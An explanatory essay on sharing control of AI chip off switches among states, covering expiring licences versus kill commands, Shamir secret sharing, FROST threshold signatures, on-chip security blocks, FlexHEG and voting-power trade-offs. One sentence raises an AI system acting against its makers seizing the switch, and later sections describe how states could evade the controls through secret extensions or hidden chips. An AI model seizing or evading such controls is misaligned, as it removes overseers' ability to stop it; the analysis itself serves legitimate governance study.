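# Shared cryptographic control of AI chip off switches and the concentration of power

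## The off switch and the dilemma it creates

An off switch for an AI chip is any mechanism in the chip that lets someone other than the chip's owner stop or slow it. Researchers in AI governance propose such switches to enforce rules on the most dangerous uses of AI, including rules that states might agree on. Whoever controls the switch also gains power over everyone who depends on the chips. Some of these researchers therefore propose sharing control of it among several states, each holding part of the cryptographic key that operates it. Whether sharing prevents a concentration of power depends on what the switch can do and on what power states and firms had before anyone built it.

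### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI chip is a processor designed for the heavy parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train a leading model. Regulators are interested in the chips because they are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models can be copied freely, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. They add that a large cluster of chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

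The chips also come from very few places. Design, circuit printing and fabrication are each so complex and costly that a handful of firms dominate them. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated advanced fabrication as of 2023. The Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the circuits. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no single state has the whole supply chain within its borders.

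An off switch needs to distinguish genuine instructions from forged ones, and digital signatures make this possible. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines a message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if an attacker alters a single character. An attacker cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A manufacturer can therefore store the public key in every chip without enabling the chip's owner to sign instructions, which leaves control of the switch with whoever can use the private key.

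Signed messages can control an off switch in two opposite ways. An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and without a valid one the chip stops or drops to a fraction of its speed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much like a commercial software licence. A licence can also expire after a set amount of computation, as does the temporary password described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A kill command is a signed order that stops a chip which would otherwise keep running. If no message arrives, a chip that needs a licence stops or slows once its licence expires, while a chip that waits for a kill command keeps running.

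Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that an unwilling owner can block a "stop" signal, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. But chips under licence also stop when a war cuts the connection or officials quarrel over renewal, even if nobody wanted them to stop.

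A required update can also work as a licence, even if it isn't called one, because anyone who can withhold the update can stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be made to run only if the owner regularly installs a signed update, perhaps every three months, to the firmware, the low-level software that checks signatures and enforces rules.

### The dilemma

The case for and against an off switch comes down to three premises:

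1. Rules on dangerous AI need enforcement, because some of the people and states under them will have strong reasons to break them.
2. A switch that can enforce the rules on an unwilling owner can also coerce that owner for any other purpose.
3. Without a switch, enforcement rests on weaker or blunter tools.

Anyone who accepts all three must choose between living with an instrument of coercion and living with poorer enforcement.

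The need for enforcement depends on how dangerous AI is. Petrie and colleagues are concerned about terrorists with new biological or cyber capabilities, AI systems that escape human control, and states that race each other into both dangers. They call these risks speculative to various degrees, and say that their whole proposal assumes AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. The dilemma arises only for readers who accept that assumption, because ordinary law would then be only a partial safeguard. A US bill that James (2026) described in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful models throttled or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Such fines work on a company with assets in the United States, but do little against a group indifferent to punishment or a state strong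 enough to resist it.

The off switch could be used for coercion because a chip can check whether a licence's signature is valid, but not why a licence was granted or refused. A regulator might refuse renewal to a laboratory that hid a dangerous training run, and a government might refuse it to win a trade dispute. In both cases the chip receives no new licence. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement for this reason, as a "single point of geopolitical leverage". Sastry and colleagues add that criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might gain control of the switch. Designers can reduce these risks by limiting what the switch can disable, for example by exempting small clusters, but a switch that can disable the most important data centres still threatens their owners.

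The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The main tool today is export control, which means refusing to sell chips to certain buyers. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of allocation "a blunt tool" because it requires knowing in advance who will misuse the chips, and it blocks harmless research as well as misuse. Some chips also get past the controls. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

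Export controls leak, but Ansari cites an assessment by the researcher Haydn Belfield that they have been "mostly successful" in curbing the spread of the best chips. Aarne and Petrie favour governance hardware, yet even they think an agreement without built-in enforcement would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, chips would only verify compliance, and states would punish cheating by ordinary means. The premise is best supported in the case of chips that have already reached the wrong hands, which a switch can stop and export controls cannot.

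### Sharing as the proposed way out

The proposed solution to the dilemma has three parts. States would split the signing key so none of them could use the switch alone. Designers would publish the firmware so outsiders could check which commands the chip will accept. The states would also jointly control the keys and the production of the security hardware.

The most developed version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues set out in 2025. A tamper-protected enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that sees everything going in and out. That processor could either produce verified records of what the chip has done or enforce a ruleset, a stored set of rules on which computations the chip will run. Under one arrangement, a group of governments would act as key holders, and all or a majority of them would have to sign each operating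 licence. Their combined approval would form a threshold signature, which can be produced only if at least a set number of key holders take part. Aarne and Petrie also want member states or an international body to keep staff at the factories and test random samples of the finished devices. Shared control does not depend on FlexHEG. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip, and mentions that several parties might have to approve the chip's use.

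The testable claim is that split keys, open firmware and joint custody let states stop dangerous computation without giving any state, or any small group, new power over the rest. Testing it requires distinguishing four kinds of power, because an off switch affects each differently.

| Power | Who has it without a switch | What a switch changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping chips already in use | The owner and the state where the chips stand | Key holders can stop chips in other countries |
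| Preventing a justified stop | The owner and the state where the chips stand | Key holders may be able to protect an offender too |
| Changing the rules | The chip maker, through signed firmware | Whoever signs the ruleset decides what chips may compute |
| Deciding who gets future chips | Chip firms and their governments | Very little |

The claim concerns only power that a party "lacked before", meaning whatever it could do with a switch but not without one, in the same world with the same chips. A government can already close a data centre on its own soil by sending the police or cutting the electricity. It can use sanctions, sabotage or force against one abroad, but these are slow or dangerous. A switch adds a quick and easy way to shut down the foreign data centre, and splitting the keys is meant to limit this added power.

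Preventing a justified stop is easier to overlook, since it can look like doing nothing. Suppose the evidence shows that a laboratory is training a system dangerous to everyone. Without a switch, the laboratory's own government can protect it by refusing to act. A shared switch can divide the power to stop the chips, but it may also let other governments protect the laboratory. If stopping the chips requires a signed kill command, a group of key holders large enough to prevent a signature, called a blocking coalition, can keep them on. If the chips need signed licences to keep running, the same refusal turns them off, and the laboratory is protected by key holders with enough shares to go on signing.

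Part of the power to change the rules already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at manufacture and verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, as Ansari describes. Whoever signs that firmware can alter how the chip behaves, and CNAS suggested that updates could soon put an early form of operating licence on exported chips. The manufacturer therefore has, but doesn't use, much of the power that a formal switch would give to key holders, and the government that regulates the manufacturer could gain control of it. Compared with this, shared keys might take power away from one state rather than give it to many.

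Supply leverage, the power to refuse a buyer future chips, parts or updates, depends very little on the off switch. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. A government can pursue that aim through export rules alone, without signing anything a chip would check, so splitting a signing key doesn't change this power.

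### Where the idea came from

The worry about remote off switches is older than today's AI chips. According to a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Britain was planning in 2010 to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. Energy companies wanted to move customers who did not pay onto prepaid tariffs without going to court. Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who controls the off switch?*, saw a strategic weakness in the plan. An attacker who took over the control centre could order every meter off, then order the meters to replace their keys with ones the company did not know. Electricians would have to bypass the meters by hand, and millions of homes might go without power for days or weeks.

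Anderson and Fuloria proposed a remedy based on shared control, which engineers had long worked on for the command of nuclear weapons. Each meter would contain the public keys of all six large British suppliers. If someone stole one supplier's private key, that supplier's customers would register with another, which would take over their meters by sending them a signed message. Because a careless supplier would lose customers, each would have good reason to guard its key.

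The two authors then found that their proposed mechanism for recovering meters after one key is stolen also lets a thief with a different company's key take over meters that were safe. They suggested requiring two companies, or one company and the regulator, to act together in any takeover, and limiting takeovers to a few thousand a day.

A fixed list of keys would also shut new firms out of the market. One option was to let any three existing suppliers admit a newcomer by signing its key, but they had no commercial reason to do so and would presumably "drag their heels". A regulator or meter maker could certify newcomers instead, but an attacker who stole its key could certify false suppliers.

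In their meter paper, Anderson and Fuloria mostly feared outsiders and disgruntled employees, whereas the proposals for AI chips must also guard against the legitimate key holders. But they did note that a government might one day black out families who missed an energy-saving target. They also recommended publishing the design for open review, and raised the possibility of keeping a backup key in a bank vault, available only when the regulator applied to a court.

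Sastry and colleagues, who cite the meter paper when they warn about remote kill switches, considered shared control for AI in 2024. They described something closer to a start switch. Chips would begin a large training run only after every party had signed the workload, and the parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Their precedent was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorised people to open it. They judged that such a scheme could diffuse power, by stopping lone actors from taking steps that endanger everyone, or could concentrate enormous power in every party with a veto. Both effects come from requiring every signature, which stops any party from starting a run alone but lets any party block one. They also recognised that the parties would need to know a lot about a training run to judge it, including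 details its developer would want to keep secret. They called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a jointly controlled off switch in use on AI chips. In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control over training runs and gave it the lowest of four feasibility grades. Ansari rated hardware off switches in general one grade higher, as technically plausible but still lacking working prototypes. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. However, the tool's stated purpose is to combat smuggling, and it belongs to one company. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years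 to make the security hardware good enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for chips with such hardware to spread widely.

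## How a signing key is split and how a chip checks it

Sharing a key among several holders is a much older problem than switching off an AI chip. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, started from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir replaced the padlocks with a single secret number, which he split using school algebra.

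### Splitting a number

Two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who splits the secret, the dealer, picks a random slope, say 4, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 4x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 11, 15 and 19, which leave remainders of 0, 4 and 8. Each holder receives one of these remainders.

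Any two holders can recover the secret, which is the value of the line at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 see the line rise from 0 to 4 in one step, so the slope is 4. One step back from holder 1's share is 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 8 in two steps, which gives the same slope. Holders 2 and 3 also find a slope of 4, and two steps back from holder 2's share is 4 − 8 = −4, which is again 7.

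One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Holder 2 knows only that the line passes through 4 at x = 2. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 2, and a secret of 5 would require a slope of 5. Exactly one slope fits each of the eleven possible secrets, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power holder 2 has.

For a threshold of k holders out of n, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, a curve that takes k points to determine. Practical schemes replace the prime 11 with one more than 70 digits long. With a threshold of three out of five, the group can lose two shares and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two learns nothing about it. The dealer can also give some holders more shares than others. In Shamir's example, the threshold is three, and a company president has three shares, each vice-president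 two and every other executive one, so the president can act alone.

### Signing without assembling the key

Plain secret sharing protects a key while it is stored, but not while it is being used. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key from them, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. The whole key exists briefly inside the machine. States that distrust each other could not easily accept such a machine for an off switch, because a state that secretly copied the key once could sign alone from then on.

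A threshold signature avoids this because the holders sign without ever putting the key together. One well-documented method is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it for the Internet Research Task Force as RFC 9591. FROST builds on the Schnorr signature, which is easiest to follow with a single signer.

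The signer has a secret key s. Everyone knows a fixed point B on an elliptic curve, and the public key is s·B, which means B added to itself s times. A computer can calculate s·B quickly, but nobody knows a feasible way to get from s·B back to s on an ordinary computer. To sign a message, the signer picks a one-time secret number r and calculates R = r·B. A hash function then turns R, the public key and the message into a number c, so that any change to the message changes c. Finally, the signer calculates

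z = r + c × s

and publishes R and z as the signature. Anyone can check it by testing whether z·B equals R + c·(public key).

This formula uses the secret key only in multiplication and addition, so the holders can divide the work. A key recovered from shares is a weighted sum of those shares. When holders 2 and 3 cooperate in the example above, the weights are 3 and −2, and 3 × 4 − 2 × 8 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Each holder can multiply their share by its weight privately and send out only a disguised result.

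Suppose c is 3, and the holders' one-time numbers are 5 and 9. Holder 2 sends 5 + 3 × 3 × 4 = 41, which leaves 8. Holder 3 sends 9 + 3 × (−2) × 8 = −39, which leaves 5. The two results add up to 13, which leaves 2. A single signer with the whole key, 7, and the one-time number 5 + 9 = 14 (which leaves 3) would have calculated 3 + 3 × 7 = 24, which also leaves 2. The signatures are the same, although neither holder revealed a share and nobody calculated the whole key.

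FROST does this in two rounds. In the first, each participating holder creates two one-time secret numbers, d and e, and publishes d·B and e·B as commitments to them. In the second, a coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments, and each holder replies with

(signature share) = d + e × ρ + c × (weight) × (key share).

The extra factor ρ is a hash of the message and all the commitments. It ties each contribution to one message and one group of signers, which blocks a kind of forgery that worked against earlier schemes. The coordinator adds up the shares and publishes the result. It never receives any secret, so a dishonest coordinator can stall the process but cannot forge a signature.

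A holder can also stall signing, because FROST needs every holder chosen for a signing run to complete it. If one refuses or sends invalid data, the run fails. Connolly and colleagues show how to identify a bad signature share and suggest excluding the holder who sent it from later runs. That works as long as enough willing holders remain to reach the threshold.

### Creating the key without a dealer

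If a dealer creates the holders' shares, the dealer has the whole key at the start. According to Connolly and colleagues, the holders must then trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the secrets confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares.

The holders can check that the dealer gave them consistent shares. In the small example, the dealer would publish 7·B and 4·B, which commit to the line without revealing it. Holder 2 calculates 7·B + 2 × (4·B) = 15·B, which is 4·B modulo 11, and compares the result with B multiplied by the share received. If the two values match for every holder, all the shares lie on the same line. No check of this kind can prove that the dealer deleted the key.

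Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every holder act as one. Suppose the three holders privately choose the lines 3 + x, 2 + 2x and 2 + x. Each holder sends every other holder the value of its line at that holder's position and keeps the value at its own. Each then adds up the values it has and takes the remainder after dividing by 11 as its share. Holder 2 has 5, 6 and 4, which add up to 15, so its share is 4. Holder 1's values add up to 11, giving a share of 0, and holder 3's add up to 19, giving a share of 8. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 4x. The holders can publish 3·B, 2·B and 2·B, which add up to the public key, without anyone learning that the secret is 7.

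A full protocol adds the consistency checks described above and makes each holder prove that it knows its own contribution, so that nobody can choose one that cancels out the others. Connolly and colleagues allow either a dealer or distributed generation, but don't specify the details of the distributed version. States setting up a shared switch would have to agree on those details separately.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

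Instead of using threshold cryptography, each key holder could create an ordinary key pair. The chip could store all the public keys and run only if, say, three of the five holders had signed.

| | One threshold signature | Several separate signatures |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | One public key | All the holders' public keys and the number required |
| What enforces the threshold | How the holders created and split the key | The chip's count of valid signatures |
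| Evidence of who signed | None in the signature | The signatures themselves |
| Replacing a holder | New shares, same public key | A new list of keys in the chip |
| A holder that drops out midway | The others start a new run | The other signatures remain valid |

A FROST signature passes the same check as one from a single signer. That keeps the chip simple, but the chip cannot confirm that the key was split. If a dealer kept a copy of the key, the dealer's signatures would look the same as the group's. Separate signatures avoid this risk because no joint key exists. They also leave a record of which states approved a licence, which the holders would have to keep themselves with FROST.

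Changing the membership is easier with a threshold signature, but old shares remain usable together. Shamir noted that a dealer can issue fresh shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve. With the line 7 + 9x, the three shares become 5, 3 and 1. An old share is useless combined with a new one, but two old shares still give 7. A state that leaves the arrangement must therefore destroy its share, and the others cannot verify that it has. If enough former holders keep their shares, they can continue signing until someone changes the public key in the chips.

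### What happens inside the chip

The most detailed public design for the chip's side is Petrie's proposal for thousands of security blocks in each AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential task, such as part of the circuitry for addition or a switch that routes data, so a chip with unlicensed blocks produces faulty results. The blocks work independently of each other and follow the same cycle:

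1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and blocks its task.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, a nonce ("number used once"), which normally reaches the authoriser through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs an operating licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and, if it is valid, raises the allowance by a set amount.
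5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. If it reaches zero, the block stops its task until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. Petrie estimates that after five years of licensing a million chips twice a day, the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed is about 1 in 10^25, though the inputs listed in the paper give 1 in 10^26. The public key is built into the chip's circuitry, so nobody can change it after manufacture, and the main design stores no secret in the chip that an owner could extract.

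Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a data centre could keep running if it lost its connection to the authoriser. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a data centre that restarted while disconnected would need new licences before it could compute again. As a fallback, Petrie suggests sending the nonces and licences by satellite or carrying them on storage devices.

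Because the public key is permanent, nobody could ever license the chips again if the private key were lost. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. But if several states share the key, anyone who can decrypt a backup of the whole key can sign alone. Splitting the key already protects against some losses, because a group of five with a threshold of three can lose two shares and still sign.

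Petrie's paper presents a design with size estimates but no built or simulated circuit. The estimates draw on components published by other engineers, chiefly a signature-checking circuit of fewer than 9,000 logic gates. That comes to about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit once designers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. This looks more like a reason to use fewer blocks than an objection to the whole idea, because 1,000 blocks, each ten times larger, would fit in the same 0.5%.

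### Joining the two halves

Petrie's paper treats the question of who authorises the chips as out of scope. It recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using the keys, to defend against key theft, but lists multi-party approval of chip use as future work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists multi-party licensing among its open research questions. Nobody has yet published a complete design that connects shared keys to these blocks, and the two would not work together without changes.

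Petrie's main block checks ECDSA signatures, a widely used standard, but FROST produces Schnorr signatures. Designers could put a Schnorr checker in the block, since Petrie allows for other public-key algorithms, or use one of the more complicated threshold protocols for ECDSA.

The number of signatures is a bigger difficulty. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day, need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If each licence required a FROST run, the holders' computers would have to exchange messages across borders at that rate, and no official could review individual requests. In practice, the states would agree on standing instructions, and their computers would sign any request that met them. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they sign, so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". A nonce is a random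 number and contains no information about where a chip is or what it will compute, so the holders would need other evidence of both. A redesigned block could accept one signature for a whole batch of nonces, which would reduce the load but not the need for evidence.

To guard against unexpected weaknesses in one type of cryptography, Petrie suggests adding some blocks that share a secret with the authoriser instead of checking a public-key signature. FROST does not cover these shared secrets. If one body kept them for convenience, it could stop the chips by itself, however carefully the states had split the main signing key.

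### How mature the parts are

In April 2026, Ansari gave low grades to hardware off switches ("requires R&D") and multiparty control ("speculative"), based on a review of published work on 20 hardware mechanisms. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

Licence checks on a chip count as "near-term" if they build on security features that Nvidia already sells, meaning that the remaining work is engineering, not fundamental research. They count as "requires R&D" if they have to withstand a hostile state that has the chip. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for the easier case. It sells licences that unlock features of Intel chips, although a single company issues them and its customers have no military reason to resist.

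Ansari lists open questions about multiparty control: how the parties would manage the keys, what happens when one does not respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. The "speculative" grade applies to the whole system and is weak evidence about the signing method. FROST has a public specification with worked examples that programmers can test their software against. It also partly solves the problem of an unresponsive party, because the protocol can be run again without it. Most of the remaining work is institutional design, plus the engineering needed to connect the signers to the chips.

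### The guarantee and its assumptions

With a threshold of k, fewer than k holders cannot feasibly sign a message that the full group has not approved, even if they control the coordinator and have seen the holders sign many other messages. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Shamir's shares, which reveal nothing however powerful the attacker's computer is. Connolly and colleagues assume that the holders created and distributed their shares securely, and that nobody can compute s from s·B. A large enough quantum computer could do that, which is a concern for chips with permanent public keys. Petrie wants some blocks to use quantum-resistant algorithms for this reason.

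The guarantee also applies only if the chips contain the right public key. If a chip accepted a second key, whoever had the matching private key could license that chip without asking any of the official holders. The holders therefore depend on whoever manufactures the chips and installs the keys.

The threshold limits power only if the holders are independent. Suppose five states share a key with a threshold of three, and one of them can give orders to two others or supplies their signing software. That state can produce licences alone, and the signatures would pass the same check as if three states had decided independently.

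## Who can stop the chips, and who can keep them running

Suppose five independent states share the signing power, and a chip runs only while it receives licences signed by at least four of them. If one state refuses to sign, the other four can keep the chips running. If any two refuse, the remaining three cannot issue new licences, and the chips stop when their existing ones expire.

The same count works for any number of key holders. Let a licence need k signatures from n holders. If n − k holders refuse, exactly k remain, which is just enough. One more refusal leaves k − 1, which is too few. So any n − k + 1 holders can stop the chips by refusing, and any k can keep them running. Adding the two numbers gives

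k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1

The total doesn't depend on k. With five holders it is always six.

States that fear abuse will want a stop to need many refusals, which means a low k, the number of signatures a licence requires. But the same rule applies to justified stops, so a low k also lets a few friendly states keep an offender's chips running. Each signature that negotiators remove from the licence requirement adds one to the number of refusals needed for any stop. Adding holders lets both numbers rise but doesn't remove the trade-off. With nine holders and a threshold of five, running the chips and stopping them each take five states, still just over half the group.

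### Licences and kill commands

A kill command can give the same groups the same powers as a licence. If the command needs signatures from m of the n holders, any m holders can stop the chips, and any n − m + 1 can keep them running by refusing to sign. Setting m to n − k + 1 lets any k holders keep the chips running, as a licence that needs k signatures does. With five holders, a licence that needs four signatures therefore matches a kill command that needs two.

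Voting theory calls this relation duality. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) defines the dual of a voting rule as the rule under which a group wins exactly when everyone outside the group would lose under the original rule. Here, a group can stop the chips exactly when the holders outside it cannot license them. The definition also covers unequal votes, so this relation between licences and kill commands holds even when the holders have unequal shares.

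A holder who doesn't sign helps to stop the chips if they need a licence to run, and helps to keep them running if they need a kill command to stop. The table shows this for five holders.

| Signatures a licence needs | Holders who can keep the chips running | Holders who can stop them | Signatures the matching kill command needs | Licence, with two holders unreachable | Kill command, with two holders unreachable |
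|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any 1 | All 5 | 5 | Any 1 of the other 3 can keep the chips running | Nobody can stop the chips |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 | 3 | The other 3 must all sign to keep them running | The other 3 must all sign to stop them |
| 4 | Any 4 | Any 2 | 2 | The chips stop | Any 2 of the other 3 can stop them |
| 5 | All 5 | Any 1 | 1 | The chips stop | Any 1 of the other 3 can stop them |

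If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of being unreachable when a licence is due, independently of the others, a licence that needs all five signatures would fail about 23% of the time, even if everyone wanted to renew it. A licence that needs four signatures would fail about 2% of the time, and one that needs three about 0.1%. A war or a fault in shared software could cut off several holders at once, so the risk at the lower thresholds is higher than calculated here.

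The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran into this problem in its 2025 election. It gave each of three trustees part of the key to the results and required all three to take part in decryption, so that no two could collude (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). One trustee lost his part, nobody could read the result, and the association held the election again (IACR, 2025). It will now require any two of the three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Two trustees will be able to decrypt votes without the third, but it will take two lost keys, rather than one, to block the count. The number of trustees needed to decrypt and the number whose lost keys would block the count still add up to four.

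If a chip's public key is permanent, the holders cannot recover from lost shares by giving the chip a new key. If n − k + 1 holders permanently lose their shares, chips that run under licence stop permanently. Under the matching kill command, the loss of k shares leaves the chips running with no way to stop them.

Parties can also stay silent deliberately, and whose refusal has an effect then depends on what happens by default. The UN Security Council had suspended sanctions on Iran as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. According to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal reported violations unless the Council voted to extend the relief, a rule meant to prevent a permanent member from vetoing their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in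 2025. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that the extension got four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. It needed nine in favor to pass, so the sanctions returned.

The relief worked like a licence that expires unless it is renewed. If the Council had instead needed a new resolution to restore the sanctions, the nine opponents of relief would have had enough votes, but Russia or China, which both voted for relief, could have vetoed it. The relief would then have continued, even though none of the 15 states had changed its position.

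Designers of AI chips cannot choose the default freely, because an unwilling owner can block a kill command no matter how many states have signed it. They therefore have to rely on a licence that expires. A longer licence gives the holders more time to restore contact, but it delays a justified stop by just as much.

### Why votes are not the same as power

States are unlikely to accept equal shares, so an agreement might give some of them more votes. Suppose holders A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and a licence needs 6 of the 10. It then takes 6 votes to keep the chips running and 5 to stop them. As before, these add up to one more than the total number of votes.

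The number of votes a holder has is a poor guide to its influence. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often each holder is decisive. A holder is decisive in a winning group if the group would no longer have enough votes without it.

| Group that can sign | Votes | Members whose departure would prevent a signature |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
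| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | None |

A has five of the 12 decisive positions, B and C have three each, and D has one, so their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B's extra vote gives it no more power than C, because either can replace the other in any winning group.

The index gives each holder the same share for stopping the chips as for running them, so it cannot show which the holder is better placed to do. For example, D is decisive in running the chips only alongside B and C, and in stopping them only alongside A. Raising the quota from 6 to 7 gives A a veto, because the other three have only 6 votes between them. A negotiator who looked only at vote shares would miss this change.

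Alliances also change how much power each holder has, which the index misses because it treats every combination of holders as equally likely. If C always votes with A, the pair has 6 votes and can sign alone, so B and D have no power. If C always votes with D instead, the three remaining players have 4, 3 and 3 votes. Any two can sign, so all three have equal power. An agreement that limits each state's votes therefore does little to limit a state that can direct another state's votes.

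### Signing, expiry and extension in FlexHEG

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, the key holders would be a small number of major states or blocs, which they call approvers. The manufacturer would put the holders' public keys into each device during assembly. Changing the ruleset would require a firmware update signed by every holder. Each update would expire after a set time, for example three months, and a device without a current update would lock down. If the holders could not agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could extend the old one.

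Updates expire because owners could otherwise keep the old rules by never installing a new update. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, so that bugs can be fixed quickly, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes another method, in which each operating licence specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may use. An owner with a three-month licence could then ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten that delay but make more work for the data centre's operator.

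The arrangement has two thresholds, one for changing the rules and one for extending them. Since an extension is enough to keep the chips running, the extension threshold determines who controls the off switch. With five holders and extension by majority, any three can keep the chips running or stop them. Changing the rules requires all five to sign, so a single holder can block a rule change but cannot stop the chips.

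Without extensions, one holder could do both. In what is called the hostage problem, it could refuse to sign the next update unless the others met its demands, and without its signature every device would lock down on the expiry date. The threat is limited because the holder's own chips use the same firmware and would lock down too, but a state with few AI chips would lose little.

Extensions solve the hostage problem but make cheating possible. Suppose all five holders sign stricter rules after a safety warning. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, any state can secretly sign an extension and keep running some of its data centres under them. The devices there cannot detect that newer rules exist.

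Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences. Requiring more signatures for an extension means more states have to cheat together, but it also brings back some of the hostage problem. If there are three holders and an extension needs two signatures, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Chips could also report which firmware version they are running and refuse to return to an older one. A state could evade this by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and moving them to a secret data centre. Each holder could also keep its private key inside a tamper-protected processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to produce conflicting updates or extensions. They leave the details of this processor to further research.

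The number of states that must cheat to issue a secret extension also depends on how many must sign the new rules. If the new rules need all five signatures and an extension needs three, all three states that sign the extension go back on their approval of the rules. If the new rules need only four signatures, the fifth state may have opposed them from the start and can sign the extension without contradicting itself, so only two others have to cheat. With separate signatures, an extension that is discovered would also show who signed it.

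### Why major states would want vetoes

Requiring unanimity is slow and lets the most risk-tolerant holder block any stricter rule. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider requiring only k of n votes to change the rules. States could have different numbers of votes, and even large multinational companies might negotiate some. Their companion report on the technology includes sample code for checking the votes and suggests that the threshold could vary, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a number within an agreed range.

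A large enough group of states could write rules against a single state. It could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly that state uses, perhaps to settle a political dispute or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which would bring back vetoes. But they think states might accept being outvoted, because each may fear that another state will become too powerful and be unsure which one.

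Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs at least n − k votes to block new rules alone, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule. The correct number is n − k + 1. In the example where A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and the threshold is 6, n − k is 4, which is what A has. If A refuses, the other three still have 6 votes and can pass the rule, so A would need 5 votes to block it. The correction doesn't affect Aarne and Petrie's wider argument, but a state that negotiated for only n − k votes would not have a veto.

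They also make a case for accepting vetoes, even over whether the chips run at all. If AI development could endanger everyone, they argue, then perhaps it should continue only with the consent of all major stakeholders. They think a veto would be most workable if it covered only chips used for research and development, while chips running finished AI systems could fall back on a guaranteed minimum of permitted computing.

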